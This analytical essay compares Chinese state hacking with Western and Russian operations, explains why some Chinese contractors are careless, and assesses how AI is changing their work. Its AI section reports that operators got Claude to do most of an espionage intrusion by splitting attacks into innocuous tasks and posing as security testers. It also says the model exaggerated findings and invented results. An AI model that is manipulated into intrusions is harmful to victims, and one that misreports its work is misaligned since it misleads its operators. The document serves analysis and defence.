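| Stealth | Moderate | High, though Singapore's telecoms companies caught it | Very high on unmonitored equipment | High in weakly defended networks | High in weakly defended networks |
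| Persistence | Low once Microsoft disabled the key | High | Very high | Very high | High |
| Operational security | Weak | Mixed | Very high | Good inside victims; relay network exposed | Mixed |
| Scale | Small by choice | Moderate | Several industries | Several sectors | Worldwide |
| Physical effects | None | None | None | Access only | None |

China matches the best Western and Russian services in persistence. BRICKSTORM's operators planned their return while the victim was still investigating, and Volt Typhoon rebuilt its network after a takedown. The makers of Snake and Coruna also continued after exposure, but their record is not clearly better.

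China also matches the best at hiding on equipment that few people monitor. It compares less well where defenders were watching. The State Department found its intruders, possibly within days, and Singapore's phone companies found theirs too. The Triangulation and SolarWinds operations each stayed hidden for more than a year, even though their targets included security companies. This is limited evidence, because Kaspersky and FireEye did eventually catch their intruders, and Western companies have more practice at finding Chinese hackers than at finding American ones.

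No Western or Russian case in the public record clearly surpasses Salt Typhoon at collecting information on a large scale. The Snowden files revealed vast American collection, but much of it depended on cables and companies within reach of American or allied law, whereas Salt Typhoon's operators had to break into the networks they collected from.

None of the five cases contains a published technical achievement equal to Flame's forged certificate or Triangulation's use of a hidden chip feature. UNC3886's zero-days come closest. Storm-0558, China's most famous operation, might belong in the same class if stealing the key was difficult, but how the hackers stole it is still not publicly known. As espionage, the best of these operations are comparable to the SVR's, particularly BRICKSTORM, which combined care, patience and good tools.

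The standard for the top tier was rare knowledge combined with staying hidden for a long time from people who were looking. The Chinese groups Storm-0558 and UNC3886 have shown rare knowledge of login systems and hypervisors, respectively. Chinese hackers also stayed hidden for long periods in the BRICKSTORM intrusions and Volt Typhoon's campaign. No single published case clearly combines both against a watchful victim, although BRICKSTORM comes close.

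### Why is there no Chinese Stuxnet?

The gap is widest in physical effects. Russia disrupted the network of Viasat, a satellite communications company, at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, probably to hamper the Ukrainian military (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In ChinaTalk's *China's Nuclear Shadow*, Jordan Schneider asked why China had done nothing comparable to that attack, Stuxnet or the Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid. Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist who studies Chinese strategy, replied that China had not shown that it could "hit send" and effectively disrupt an adversary's infrastructure.

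That still appears to be true in late 2026. The Chinese cases published this year involve spying, hidden access and networks of hijacked devices, but no blackout or wrecked machine. Other countries' hackers have been less restrained. Teo mentions a failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025. In August, *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026) reported an attack that succeeded.

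The British case makes it hard to believe that China is unable to cause an outage. Few people would rank Iran's hackers above China's, and Volt Typhoon has had years of access to power and water companies. China could very probably shut down a poorly defended plant. No public evidence shows whether it could do what Stuxnet did and damage a particular machine without its operators understanding why.

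China also has good reasons to hold back. It has not fought a major war since the late 1970s, so it has had less occasion for sabotage than Russia. Michael Horowitz, a former US defence official who took part in the interview, finds the lack of attacks less puzzling than Cunningham does. Once hackers use their access to break something, the victim looks for them everywhere, and they may lose the rest of their access. It makes more sense to save it for a war over Taiwan.

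Cunningham adds that Beijing wants tight control over these weapons to avoid blowback. Around 2012, the Chinese military reviewed its hacking and concluded that its units were too poorly coordinated and that careless operations could harm the national interest. Before the reforms of 2014 and 2015, military hackers had apparently been stealing American companies' secrets without their leaders' approval. After that experience, China's leaders might well forbid a demonstration on a foreign power grid, even if their hackers were confident it would work.

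Cunningham still finds this restraint puzzling, because countries usually want to demonstrate a weapon meant to deter, and cyber weapons are unusually uncertain. A service that never carries out an attack also can't learn from one. Even Sandworm's second attack on Ukraine's grid partly failed. Chinese operators would have to do better on their first attempt, probably against many targets at once and in the middle of a war.

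China is at least studying Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine. Recorded Future's *China’s Government Is Learning From Russia’s Cyberattacks Against Ukraine* found Chinese procurement documents that refer to the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, several of which require the ability to counter or simulate it. A simulation could train defenders as well as attackers, so this is only modest evidence of offensive preparation. Cheung (2026), in *Cyber Lessons From Russia’s War in Ukraine*, reports that Chinese analysts blame the disappointing results of Russia's early cyber campaign on institutional flaws. Many Western analysts concluded instead that hacking matters less in war than expected. If the Chinese analysts are right, a better-organised force could achieve more than Russia did, but the PLA has reorganised its cyber forces twice since 2015 and has not yet used them in a war.

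Restraint is therefore the more likely reason China hasn't launched such attacks, but they still might not work if it did. China has demonstrated less than the United States or Russia, and its ability could lie anywhere between causing local outages and disrupting whole sectors. Cunningham thinks this uncertainty helps make the threat credible, because an attack might fail but no American president could count on that.

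## Why are some Chinese groups careless while others are hard to find?

As far as Mandiant could see, the BRICKSTORM operators never used the same control domain against two victims. During the same years, another group hacking for the Chinese state used web addresses containing its own name, one of them registered until 2032. The most likely reason for this gap is how China buys hacking. Many separate offices order work from a large, cheap market of companies, where few people lose much when an investigator finds them.

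### What the careless groups got wrong

Hafnium's campaign against Exchange mail servers in early 2021 is still the most conspicuous Chinese operation on record. The security company ESET counted at least ten groups exploiting the same flaws, many of them linked to China and several of them active before Microsoft released a fix. The intruders installed web shells, small programs that let someone control a server through a web page, and left them in place where any criminal could use them. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court order to delete them from hundreds of American machines. In *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy*, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas calls the campaign "indiscriminate" and alleges that the MSS directed it.

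If Maschmeyer is right that the hackers widened the campaign only after someone had detected it, acting so conspicuously made sense for them, but it was still careless with China's interests. That July the United States, Britain and other allies publicly blamed hackers linked to the MSS.

Citizen Lab's *Tall Tales* (2026), based on an investigation with the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes two groups aligned with China that impersonated journalists and activists to phish others. Their targets included Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists. One group, GLITTER CARP, kept reusing the same infrastructure, which helps investigators connect its attacks. The other, SEQUIN CARP, had a better method, which was to persuade people to give an app access to their account instead of asking for a password. It also invented detailed characters to write the messages,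 but made mistakes in running them. Few activists have a security team, so the hackers may not lose many victims through mistakes like these.

Other mistakes expose the hackers themselves. Since 2017 an anonymous blog called Intrusion Truth has named people it accuses of hacking for China, along with their companies and the MSS offices that employ them. In 2018 it published Uber receipts that it said showed a member of APT10 travelling to the MSS office in Tianjin, a slip much like the GRU man's taxi receipt. US indictments of alleged members of APT3, APT10 and APT40 followed the blog's posts on those groups. But nobody has established who runs the blog. If an intelligence service supplies the names, the public clues may be a cover story for secret sources, in which case the hackers were less careless than they look.

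An indictment has little effect on a hacker who stays in China. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei while he was on holiday in July 2025, and Italy extradited him to Texas the following April. Prosecutors accuse him of taking part in the Exchange campaign and stealing COVID-19 research. They say he worked for Shanghai Powerock, a company, on behalf of the MSS and its Shanghai bureau (SecurityWeek, *Alleged Chinese State Hacker Extradited to US*). Xu has pleaded not guilty and says the Italians detained the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*).

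The charges were secret until the arrest, so Xu had no specific warning. Still, if he did what prosecutors allege, a trip to a NATO country was an obvious risk, and apparently nobody stopped him from going. A ministry can easily take away its own officers' passports, but it has less control over a company's employees, especially years after the job.

### QTFY

One group, QTFY, made most of these mistakes and still broke into American national laboratories. It belonged to a small company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, founded in 2018. In August 2026, the US Department of Justice announced that officials had seized the web domains behind the two main products, QScan and QTRouter (*Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms*, 2026). QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and could attack them with a library of more than 200 exploits. On a single day in 2024, it processed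 over two million tasks. QTRouter hid the hackers' location by sending their traffic through hijacked household devices and commercial proxy servers.

How the FBI first found the group is not public. The fullest account, FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written partly by US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force, lists plenty of traces that could have led there:

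- The group put its initials in domains such as qtcyber, qt-team and qtproxy. Another domain spelled out the company's name, xinjiuwei.
- An email account named qtfy100 received complaints about attacks, the first in November 2019 from an American site important to national security. Another, in August 2020, read "Attacking healthcare in a pandemic is just wrong."
- The group left parts of its system for managing hijacked devices in web directories that anyone could open.
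- Distinctive browser labels from addresses in China indicated that government staff in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan were using QTRouter, as well as QTFY's own people.

Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the American telecoms company Lumen, also tracked the platforms for a year and passed its findings to US agencies. It saw administrators logging in from internet addresses in Nanjing, the Chinese company's home city. Uren (2026) points out in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the developers had also written fixed domains into both products, so American officials could disrupt both products with only a court order for those domains.

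QTFY's results were mixed. Of the 23 entries in the agencies' timeline of its activity, eight describe scans that did not lead to a break-in, including scans of the US Senate and of election systems. An attempt to break into NASA failed because NASA had already patched the flaw. The Justice Department at first called NASA, the Senate and the Federal Reserve victims. *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports that the department corrected this two days later, saying the hackers had targeted all the agencies it named but compromised only some.

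The group's successes were serious, though. In May 2024 it stole data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, including American defence contractors. That September it used zero-days in a product from the software company Ivanti to get into three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a maker of security devices.

A group can therefore have access to zero-days and still sign its own servers. QTFY may not have found the zero-days itself, since its members buy and sell exploits in freelance hacking networks. They also play the attackers in exercises that test the defences of Chinese infrastructure, and they used the Ivanti zero-days directly after one such exercise. The timing suggests that they got the flaws, or at least the idea, from other participants.

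### How the work reaches the operators

The MSS has a headquarters in Beijing and offices in the provinces and largest cities, and many of the hackers US prosecutors have named worked for those local offices. Prosecutors linked APT40 to the Hainan office, which they say hid its hackers behind a front company. They linked another group, APT31, to the Hubei office and a company in Wuhan. Xu's alleged superiors were in Shanghai.

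The PLA and the police draw on the same pool of companies as the MSS offices. According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), QTFY's tools mainly served the MSS and the PLA. By June 2026 the company had business ties with two MSS units. One, Unit 0718, had also dealt with a company that the US government associates with Salt Typhoon. The other, in the southern region of Guangxi, had given two contracts to i-Soon, a better-known contractor, in 2019.

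QTFY left its tools in open directories, but it also had a relationship with the Jilin branch of CNITSEC, a state centre that tests the security of information technology and handles some of the government's most sensitive technical knowledge. As of 2021 the centre was giving software flaws to an MSS bureau to review before they were published. The agencies do not allege that the centre gave any of these flaws to QTFY.

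Some of QTFY's work came from larger private companies. QTFY's staff included former PLA members, who used old connections to win contracts and subcontracts for targeting critical infrastructure. With enough layers of subcontracting, an office that orders an intrusion might not know who carries it out, let alone whether they know how to avoid detection.

### Prices and pay at i-Soon

The best view of this market comes from i-Soon's internal files. In February 2024 somebody posted more than 500 of them online, including contracts, price lists, product manuals and staff chats. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which is good evidence that the files are real. A year later American prosecutors added their own account. Apostol's *12 Chinese Nationals Charged by US Justice Department* lists i-Soon employees, two officers of the Ministry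 of Public Security and hackers from a separate group, APT27, among the accused.

i-Soon's prices were low. Prosecutors said it charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The leaked files show that it earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from other ministries. Access to a website of the Vietnamese traffic police cost $15,000.

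Exploit brokers publicly offer millions of dollars for a way into a fully updated iPhone. A company paid $55,000 for a job can't afford to use up something that valuable on it, or to build new servers and malware for every victim. It will reuse what it has and look for targets that are still vulnerable to old methods. Much of what looks like carelessness may therefore be the result of small budgets.

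i-Soon's staff were not happy. They complained about their pay, which for ordinary employees averaged about $1,000 a month by one reading of the files, and some hoped to move to larger security companies. Discipline was loose as well. When one employee hacked a university that was not on the target list, his supervisor brushed it off as an accident. A bored, badly paid hacker who picks extra targets for himself is a danger to any operation, however good his code is. He may also be the kind of employee who leaks the files, though nobody has shown publicly who did.

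The quality of i-Soon's products is harder to judge, because much of the evidence is sales material, which doesn't show that they worked. The company advertised tools for controlling Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android devices, a system for taking over accounts on X, and a spying device disguised as a portable battery. Unit 42 found better evidence when it matched internet addresses in the files to two known operations. One was a hacking campaign against Tibetan groups. In the other, hackers tampered with software from Comm100, a Canadian supplier of customer-chat systems, to reach its customers. The Comm100 attack was far smaller than the SolarWinds operation but similar in principle, so i-Soon or someone sharing its servers could do more than guess passwords.

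i-Soon also hacked without orders. Prosecutors said it sometimes broke in on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS and the police, spread over 31 provinces and cities. This matters for any theory about why Chinese hacking is so uneven. When a company chooses a target and looks for a buyer afterwards, no official has decided how much care the operation deserves.

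### Shared suppliers

Companies also sell to the hackers themselves. ShadowPad, an implant that several Chinese groups have used since 2017, appears to be a private product that its developers sell to a few customers. Black Lotus Labs calls QTFY's company a "quartermaster" because it provided scanning and disguise for several groups that then did their own spying.

QTFY's relay network was cleverer than its choice of domain names. The group bought expensive subscriptions to Fastlink, one of the proxy services that many people in China pay for to get around state internet censorship. It then sent the hackers' traffic through the same servers used by thousands of people watching videos. Fastlink changes its addresses regularly, so defenders can't rely on blocking a fixed list. Using the service also spared the group much of the work of hijacking and maintaining devices.

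Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that sells to the government, provided similar services. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026), hackers working for the company ran a tool called FishHub and a scanning tool called Microscan, which operated partly through hijacked household devices. Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, said China relies on such companies to expand "the reach and scale" of its hacking.

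The MIVD found that parts of a single PLA unit competed over the same type of edge device, which suggests that no central office divides up the work, despite so much sharing. Competition isn't necessarily waste, since two teams may find different flaws in the same firewall. But if even one military unit doesn't coordinate its search for flaws, it seems unlikely that anyone enforces a common standard of care across the army, the MSS offices, the police and all their contractors.

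### Testing three explanations

Researchers tend to give one of three reasons for these groups' carelessness. Each reason leads to different expectations about who makes mistakes and where.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| The operators lack skill | The same teams blunder against every target, including important ones, and also struggle to break in |
| Nobody punishes them for being caught | Operators hide from their victims but hardly bother to hide who they are, and carry on after exposure |
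| The state sends cheap teams to easy targets | Weak teams attack poorly defended victims, while careful teams get the hard and valuable ones |

Lack of skill explains the phishing groups' carelessness reasonably well. SEQUIN CARP had put real effort into its invented characters and gained nothing by mishandling them. It is a weaker explanation for QTFY, which ran a large technical system for years and got into national laboratories. But breaking in and covering one's tracks are separate skills, and Chinese hacking contests award prizes for working exploits, not for concealment. A market that recruits from such contests could easily produce people who are much better at breaking in than at covering their tracks.

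The lack of a penalty explains QTFY better. The group paid for premium servers to disguise its traffic from victims, then managed those servers through a domain with its initials in it. Its product included hiding from victims but apparently not from the FBI. The domain is registered until 2032, so the group probably didn't expect to have to abandon it quickly. It also kept its name after the complaints of 2019 and 2020.

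Exposure also does little lasting damage to the companies. The October seizures were the second American action against Integrity Tech in two years. The first, in September 2024, took down Raptor Train, a network of hijacked devices that was more than four years old. Uren reports that after the United States disrupted one of Volt Typhoon's relay networks in late 2023, a sister network more than doubled in size.

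The threat of prison has so far mostly affected hackers who leave China. Embarrassment may matter more to Beijing than to the hackers. China's hacking moved from PLA units to the MSS and its contractors after 2015, following years of public exposure, and a contractor is easier to disown than a military unit. If deniability was part of the reason for the move, exposure did change China's behaviour, but it led China to use more contractors and probably made its hacking more careless.

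This explanation can't easily account for the care that the BRICKSTORM operators took, since they face no more risk of arrest than QTFY does. But they had more to lose if they were discovered. An intruder inside an important software supplier has access that took months to get and could lead to hundreds of other companies, and discovery can lose him that access even if nobody ever learns his name. Losing any one target matters much less to a group that runs two million scans in a day.

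Buchanan's principle of using the minimum skill implies that China deliberately sends less skilled teams to easy targets. Some evidence supports this: phishing groups target activists, while hackers used BRICKSTORM against law firms and technology companies. But QTFY was scanning the Energy Department in its first year, and companies rather than an elite unit supplied Salt Typhoon, perhaps the most valuable campaign. i-Soon sometimes picked targets before it had a customer, which looks more like a market than a plan. Low prices push weak companies towards easy victims, much as a plan would, but nothing stops those companies from trying a national laboratory when they obtain a suitable exploit.

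The lack of a penalty therefore probably explains most of the mistakes that reveal who the hackers are, while poor skill and low prices explain more of the clumsy phishing and reused tools. Parts of the MSS or the PLA may have a deliberate policy, but there is little public evidence of one. A contractor that is careless mainly because it faces no consequences could improve quite quickly if it suddenly had a reason to be careful, whereas a lack of skill would give defenders a lasting advantage.

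### Do careless contractors endanger the best teams?

Sharing creates a risk for the careful groups too. Black Lotus Labs argues that taking down one supplier harms several campaigns at once, but watching the supplier may be more useful. The researchers found that most of the important networks QScan had examined later received traffic through the group's relay servers, so anyone who had found the supplier could make a good guess at its customers' next targets. The browser labels that revealed government users in four parts of China are a more direct example of a contractor exposing its clients.

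Contractors can also ruin an exploit that a better team was using quietly. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI reported that a group it calls Houken used the same three Ivanti flaws as QTFY, in the same month, against organisations in France. Houken used an odd mix of zero-days, a sophisticated rootkit and ordinary open-source tools, according to ANSSI. The agency suspected a division of labour, in which one party finds the flaws, a second uses them widely to collect access, and others take over the victims they want. The two groups may share members or a supplier, or have bought from the same seller. Each additional user of a zero-day makes its discovery more likely, and once the maker fixes the flaw, every group loses it. Several groups also had the Exchange flaws before the fix.

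On the other hand, shared tools protect the hackers who use them by making attacks harder to attribute. An analyst who finds ShadowPad on a server can tell that the intruder probably works for China, but not for which office or company. Shared tools also led to the early mistake over the "Winnti Group".

The best teams seem to keep some distance from the market. BRICKSTORM's operators used new domains and malware samples for each victim, which would have limited the damage if a supplier had failed them. The separation is incomplete, since a second cluster later used BRICKSTORM too. No published case clearly shows a contractor's mistake leading investigators to one of China's most carefully hidden operations. That is only mildly reassuring for China, because an agency with such a lead would have good reason to keep it secret and go on watching.

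## Is AI making Chinese operations better or only faster?

So far, AI has mostly made Chinese hacking faster. In two of the three best-documented cases, hackers used it to attack many targets at once, and the attacks were conspicuous. In the third, a careful group seems to have used AI to build more tools than it could easily have written by hand. AI is also beginning to find flaws that nobody knew about, which is a gain in skill. But little evidence supports the claim that China has had a system for doing this for years.

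### Claude as the hacker

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed a group using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic made this attribution with "high confidence". The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

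The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. It divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

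In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes checking the result. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed ten minutes of checking, one person could supervise six such jobs at once.

The campaign is much weaker evidence of skill. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security-testing tools. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Nobody knows whether the group would have broken into more or fewer of the 30 targets without AI.

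Anthropic called the operation highly sophisticated. But its later analysis found that the group had used about as many techniques as hackers Anthropic rates a medium risk, and that the campaign stood out for how an AI agent coordinated those techniques. Lawfare reports that some security researchers were sceptical because open-source tools should be fairly easy for defenders to detect, but it argues that the innovation was the framework, not any single tool. That seems right, but the framework shows that the operators were good software engineers, not that they could get past a strong defence.

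The hackers' operational security was poor because they ran a spying campaign through an American company's AI service, which let that company study their activity, ban their accounts and warn their victims. The BRICKSTORM operators would be unlikely to accept such a risk. But Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams once it had collected what it wanted. If so, the easily detected work may have served stealthier teams, much as ANSSI suspected in the Houken case.

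Hackers can avoid this kind of exposure by using models that anyone can download. In *Dark models* (2026), Lee points out that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind Chinese models don't publish reports on criminal use of their products. He cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models.

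Lee also describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government, which the Israeli firm Dream investigated. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream couldn't tell which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but named no culprit. Investigators may therefore learn less about future campaigns than they did about the one that used Claude.

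### Artex and the federal breaches

Artex, an open-source program, uses AI agents to automate steps of an intrusion that once needed a person. The Chinese security engineer Li Puhua released it in August 2026 as a tool for defenders. It has no AI model of its own, so users connect one. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports the FBI's finding that attackers most often chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which are capable, cheap and rarely refuse when users describe the work as security testing. Li took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate.

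The FBI said some intruders using Artex had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It also said that people with minimal technical expertise could use the tool to run complex operations against several targets at once.

On 4 December the New York Times reported that US officials now think hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks, and that the hackers used Artex (summarised in Constantin 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The hackers got into an intelligence system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. They probably also broke into the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use.

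Officials are more confident about China's role than they were in November, but "most likely" still leaves room for doubt. Only some of the officials and experts the paper spoke to linked the FBI and Agriculture Department breaches to China. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story, says the hackers are "suspected". The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately comment, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

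The victims' names make the breaches sound more impressive than the evidence supports. Reuters calls the CIA and FBI networks sensitive, but a Nextgov headline describes the hacked intelligence system as unclassified, and the Times said it wasn't clear how significant the breaches were. Artex typically bombards its targets with exploits for known, unpatched flaws. If the hackers got into these systems that way, a competent defender could have kept them out, and the breaches are better evidence of poor American maintenance than of Chinese skill. No public account yet explains how they got into each system.

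Joe Lin, whose company sells offensive hacking tools, says that with this speed "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth". Artex makes its users more sophisticated by his own standard of speed and scale, but his remark suggests why that standard is too simple. The FBI's findings support him, since Artex makes so many attempts that it sets off defenders' sensors. But in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Amazon executives say that attackers can move quickly and still blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces. An alarm is also of little use if the intruder finishes before anyone responds.

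Artex has attracted good teams as well as weak ones. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group called Crystal Typhoon, and North Korean groups among its users. Microsoft says they use it to speed up work they were already doing, such as reconnaissance and attacks on passwords. Artex suits Salt Typhoon well because it automatically tries known flaws, which the group already relied on. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the Times that China's hackers are often among the first to adopt a better tool. Salt Typhoon was using Artex within about three months of its release, which fits his description. Adopting tools quickly is also a strength, though it reflects organisation more than technical skill.

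Finding Artex on a network doesn't show that China was responsible, so the officials who blame China for the federal breaches need other evidence. Criminals use Artex too, and the FBI's alert cites a count of more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the open internet. A tool's origin can also be misleading. The Hacker News (2026) reported that, in an earlier case, a suspected Russian-speaking hacker attacked Fortinet firewalls with CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool whose developer is based in China and, in one researcher's assessment, has some ties to the Chinese government.

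### A careful group with more tools

The third case began around October 2025, when the security company Bitdefender detected one suspicious infection at a Central Asian government body that deals with economic policy. After months of searching, Bitdefender uncovered a spying operation that had been running for most of a year. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) describes seven remote-access tools, which let an intruder control a machine from afar. Five were new to researchers.

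The group behind the tools worked carefully. It changed encryption keys, server addresses and file names between versions of a tool. Most of the tools started with few functions and downloaded others only when the operator needed them, so a defender who found one would see little of what it could do. The main tool received commands through a shared Google Drive folder, so its traffic looked like ordinary office work. Another used a different encryption key for each victim. Bitdefender counted at most about 65 infections, few enough to suggest that the group chose its targets.

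The evidence of AI is subtler than in the other two cases. One finished tool still contained test code and used the encryption key "0123456789abcdef", and another used the key "change_this_key". Two tools in different programming languages had such similar designs that someone may have written one plan and had an AI carry it out twice. Bitdefender has medium confidence that the group used AI to help write its code. Two of the documents the group used to trick victims were unmistakably AI-generated, but they show only that it used AI for bait.

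Medium confidence seems about right, or slightly generous, because hurried people make the same mistakes without AI. The FSB's programmers left comments in Snake and gave it a key that was too short, long before AI could write such code. Zugec thinks AI did not lower the quality of the tools, but an encryption key that anyone could guess is a weakness whether a person or AI chose it.

Bitdefender also has only medium confidence in the link to China. The link depends on the choice of victims, internet addresses belonging to China Unicom, and tools that resemble those of known Chinese groups. The timing of the commands also fitted a working day in China's time zone, but Bitdefender could date only 37 of them. It declined to name a group because Chinese groups share tools so widely.

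*China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) contrasts the "error-prone and noisy" Claude campaign with SilkParasite's discipline. If both judgments are correct, AI helped a competent team more than it helped the people behind the Claude campaign. Uren expects a group that can quickly write new tools to lose less each time a security company exposes the old ones. He also thinks attribution will get harder, because private tools no longer link one intrusion to another if a group can build a new one for every few victims. Bitdefender still connected all seven of SilkParasite's tools, because the group used the main one to install the other six.

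More code did not make SilkParasite a top-tier operation. Its operators usually got in by the old method of persuading officials to open malicious Office documents, and Bitdefender reports no zero-days. The BRICKSTORM operators used a new malware sample for each victim, with no known help from AI. AI may let groups below the very best take the same care.

The three cases differ in what the hackers gained:

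| Case | What AI did | Main gain | Main weakness | Link to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign | Most of the hacking, under supervision | Scale | Invented results; the AI's maker could see the activity | High confidence |
| Artex breaches | Automated the steps of an attack | Speed and scale | Noise; usual reliance on known flaws | "Most likely", according to officials |
| SilkParasite | Probably helped to write tools | Operational security and persistence | Guessable keys and leftover test code | Medium confidence |

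### Did China build its own Mythos years ago?

None of these cases shows AI giving hackers the rare knowledge that distinguishes the best operations. An AI model that finds unknown flaws could come closer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, unveiled in spring 2026, has found thousands of them on its own. At first, only a few dozen large organisations could use it.

The most dramatic claim about China is that it may have built its own, more autonomous version of Mythos a few years ago. Nikita Shah repeats this claim for CSIS, but it remains a rumour because she doesn't give a source, name the system, or identify any flaw it found or any operation that used it.

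Two public developments could have inspired it. China has long encouraged automated hacking through contests. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted at least seven since 2017, when a team from a PLA university won the first. In 2019 the military began running its own. The contests prove that China took the idea seriously early on and that the PLA could see the best entries, but not that any entry could do what Mythos does.

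The other candidate is 360 Digital Security Group, a large Chinese security company. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reports 360's claim that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws, some of them in Microsoft Office. The company later put the number at more than 3,400 and said that Chinese authorities had validated over 100, according to OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*. That is only about 3% of the total, although the rest may not have been checked yet. Eugenio Benincasa, who studied 360's announcements, thinks the company's abilities are maturing even if it overstates them. But SecurityWeek notes that 360 made its claims in the weeks around the unveiling of Mythos, when it had an obvious reason to present itself as a rival. The claims also describe recent work, not a system that is several years old.

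In The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, says that China can't wait for its AI models to catch up fully before it starts looking for flaws. His company makes up for weaker models with security expertise and other automated tools. In the same article, Jie Tang, who founded the Chinese AI company Z.ai, predicts that China will have a Mythos-class model before the first quarter of 2027.

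Tang's own company, Z.ai, reached that level sooner. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that by the end of September 2026 Anthropic had tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and found hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos, with weak safeguards. That was about half a year after Mythos appeared, at the fast end of the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic's chief executive had suggested Chinese developers might need. It also fits the CFR study's estimate that the United States leads by months. A secret system could still exist, but the public record shows that China is behind and catching up quickly.

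Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, also sounds worried about American models. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen warned that some countries can now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, which puts China's critical infrastructure at risk. If the rumour were true, his own ministry would probably be using the Chinese system. But his article is weak evidence against the rumour, because a spy chief with a secret advantage would still have good reason to complain about his rivals. He also criticised American export controls in the article.

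A better sign that AI can supply skill comes from a case that Martin reports. According to Anthropic, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan used Claude to search for flaws automatically and found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic's account, as Martin reports it, doesn't tie the group to the Chinese state. Still, finding zero-days in a security product used to require rare expertise, and people at the start of their careers have now done it with an AI model they could use from home.

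### Does AI help weak groups more than strong ones?

AI seems to make hacking groups more equal at breaking in. A beginner with Artex can try known flaws against many targets in an afternoon, and the Hunan students show that ordinary teams may soon be able to find unknown flaws too. The cost is also low. Greig reports that Amazon found China-linked groups that used Artex to steal access keys for AI models, then used the stolen access to hunt for more keys. With free software and nearly free AI, a contractor working at i-Soon's prices would have much less reason to stick to easy victims.

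The gap in staying hidden looks harder to close. AI won't prevent mistakes like a contractor putting its initials in a web address, and a tool that makes thousands of attempts gives defenders more to notice. The results also depend on who uses the AI. Bitdefender found that another group, APT36, had mostly let AI generate its malware, which produced a lot of mediocre code. SilkParasite's programmers apparently did the engineering themselves and used AI to go faster. Zugec expects the most capable groups to adopt AI slowly and to avoid using it where mediocre code would expose them.

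The typical Chinese operation will probably get faster and succeed more often, but it may not get much quieter. Trend Micro first saw China-aligned groups use generative AI across several stages of their attacks in the first half of 2026, so most of this change is less than a year old. In March, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) still described AI mainly as a way for people to work faster while keeping control of targets and decisions, and it called the use of AI agents early experimentation. By November, Microsoft was naming the state groups that used Artex.

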